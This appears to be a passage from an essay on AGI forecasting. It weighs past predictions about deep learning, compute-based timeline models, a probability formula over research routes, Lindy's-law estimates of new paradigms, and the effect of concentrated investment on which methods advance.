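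Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, says the "age of scaling" has given way to another age of research, but with bigger computers. People at the leading laboratories disagree about how much is missing from current systems, but most expect it to come from neural networks.

All of these people have interests at stake. Fortune (2025) points out that predictions of early AGI help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on hardware. University researchers made up most of AAAI's sample, and their work competes for money and attention with the methods they were asked to judge.

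### How earlier predictions turned out

Supporters of deep learning have often expected it to change work sooner than it has. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because networks would read scans better than people within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links to a recent assessment that AI has changed radiologists' work but not replaced them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said only that AI at or above human level "could come as early as 2026". AI has since reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad but has not taken over most jobs, so whether he was right depends on how human level is defined.

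Critics have more often been wrong about what networks could learn. In 2021 the AI100 panel wrote that the dominance of deep learning "may be coming to an end" (AI100, 2021), but that dominance grew. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, reports that the panel's successors admit few people predicted where AI would be in 2026. In 2022 LeCun said that even a hypothetical "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. LLMs were answering questions like this within about a year. Less than two months after Knoop and Chollet claimed that deep learning could not win the ARC Prize without program synthesis, o3 put the claim in doubt.

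Marcus's record is harder to judge because he has made two different claims. He said in 2022 that scaling would not lead to AGI, and nobody has shown that larger networks alone are enough. He has also said that the benefits of scaling are already fading. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores since then came largely from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and running code. That supports his view that size is not enough, but it is evidence against any suggestion that systems built around LLMs had stopped improving.

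Advocates of symbolic AI also made bad predictions. Lenat, for example, expected Cyc to be ready to learn by reading in 1993. These examples are not a random sample, since people remember bold predictions better than cautious ones. But they suggest that success on a hard test is weaker evidence about jobs than deep learning's supporters think, and that a network's failure on a test today is weak evidence that networks will always fail it.

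### How forecasts build in a method

Some forecasters assume that deep learning will lead to transformative AI and estimate when. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of that time. If a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in 30 years, or about a billion seconds. Her highest estimate, about 10⁴¹ operations, was based on all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. She weighted these and several intermediate estimates, then predicted when cheaper hardware, better algorithms and larger budgets would make the training affordable. Her median date was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

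The AI Futures Model, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, instead starts from the trend in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete. It extends that trend to the point where AI could do all of an AI company's coding, then estimates how much this would speed up further research. The dates in both forecasts assume that the present line of development continues far enough to produce the capabilities they predict.

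*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes whether scaling is enough as arguably the central disagreement in the field. One reason for doubt is the limited supply of training data. The paper cites an estimate that LLMs will use up the available high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also raises the question of whether training on human data limits a model to human concepts.

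Broad surveys usually collect only dates, not views on which approach will succeed. Müller and Bostrom's question about dates, for example, did not mention methods. Each respondent had to weigh the possible methods privately, so the answers don't show whether two people who gave 2040 expected the same one.

The following formula makes that weighing explicit:

P(transformative AI by a date) = Σ P(route) × P(transformative AI by that date | route)

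The sum runs over all the routes, and each possible future must belong to exactly one of them. Suppose there are only two, "the current line is enough" and "it needs something fundamentally different". A forecaster gives the first a probability of 0.7, and a 60 percent chance of success by 2040 if it is the right one. The second has a probability of 0.3 and a 10 percent chance of success by then. The total is

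0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45

A sceptic who puts the probability that deep learning will be enough at only 0.4, but agrees about everything else, gets a 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30 probability of transformative AI by 2040. These invented numbers illustrate how someone can think deep learning will probably not be enough and still see a substantial chance of transformative AI by then.

### How soon could something new arrive?

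The sceptic's forecast depends heavily on the 10 percent. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues for a higher figure, using a rule of thumb called Lindy's law. If t years have passed since the last advance of a certain size, the chance of another within the next y years is

y / (t + y)

Transformers were nine years old in 2026, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years is 3/(9 + 3), or 25 percent. The chance of an advance as important as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, reaches 25 percent after a little over five years.

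The rule is crude, and the result depends on which earlier advance we choose for comparison. If the missing idea is as fundamental as neural networks, which date from the 1950s, the chance of finding it under this rule takes more than 20 years to reach 25 percent. AGI might also need two new ideas in sequence. The essay argues that developers could quickly scale up a new method because the data centres already exist. This argument works for a new type of network but less well for symbolic or probabilistic methods, which use today's processors much less efficiently.

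If we nevertheless use 25 percent for the second route by 2040, the forecasts come closer together:

| Probability that the current line is enough | Forecast if the other route has a 10% chance | Forecast if the other route has a 25% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 45% | 49.5% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 39% |

### Why the routes affect each other

If the routes influence each other, the formula is still correct, but forecasters can't choose its numbers separately. Deep learning already helps researchers who work on alternatives. LLMs write descriptions for planners, and coding agents can build a new solver or test an unusual learning method in days. Altman suggested using AI to look for the next architecture. So LLMs could shorten the search for a transformative system even if they never become transformative themselves.

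How much AI agents could speed up AI research is uncertain. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. Before the experiment, 12 of the paper's co-authors estimated the chance that an agent would write a paper the original researchers would accept, and seven estimated 30 percent or less. Seven of the 12 expected a lack of creativity and judgement to be the main reason for failure, and only one expected poor execution. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both papers. Two papers are a tiny sample, but the result suggests that agents currently help more with testing new ideas than with coming up with them.

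The routes could also fail together. If LLMs stopped improving, investors might cut spending on AI of every kind, including the startups trying to replace LLMs. A shortage of text would hurt LLMs most, while LeCun's systems could still learn from video.

Forecasters also have to decide how to classify hybrid systems. Brockman could count a network that calls a planner and writes its own programs as a success for the current line of research, while Marcus could count the same system as neurosymbolic. They might then give very different probabilities to the two routes while expecting the same system.

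### The effect of concentrated investment

Private investment in AI in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026). That total covers every kind of AI, but most of the large spending announced by AI companies is for training and running neural networks. The 2025 total is about 1,400 times what Cyc cost over four decades, not adjusted for inflation.

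Research has also become concentrated on neural networks. In a discussion reported by the Computing Community Consortium, Danks said that counting published papers understates their dominance, because companies do much of the work and often don't publish it. Mitchell said that researchers tend to follow fashion and that funding agencies reinforce this. Chollet's complaint that OpenAI delayed AGI rests on the same concern.

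Part of deep learning's lead must come from its greater funding. If every tenfold increase in spending improved any method by the same amount, a method with 100 times the funding would be two such improvements ahead even if the method itself were no better. The progress of mixed-integer solvers shows that symbolic methods can also improve greatly when many people work on a shared problem.

But deep learning also attracted money because it produced results. Neural networks sharply reduced speech recognition errors in 2011, years before the present boom. Stockfish's volunteer developers adopted a small neural network because it won more games. Money would not have solved every problem with the alternatives either, since Cyc never began learning by reading despite decades of development.

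Comparisons with equal budgets would help separate the two effects. They are rare, and even contests that limit computing may let entrants start from networks that someone else paid to train. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing* quotes a different criticism from Stuart Russell, who served on the AAAI panel. He told New Scientist that the investment in scaling was misplaced because no comparable effort went into understanding how the systems work.

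A forecaster predicting which route will reach transformative AI first should account for funding, because the best-funded method has an advantage. A government deciding what research to support needs to know how much the next million dollars would achieve. It could reasonably expect deep learning to get there first and still fund probabilistic programming or program synthesis, where a million dollars might double a research group's budget. The same sum would make no noticeable difference to a company planning to spend hundreds of billions on data centres.
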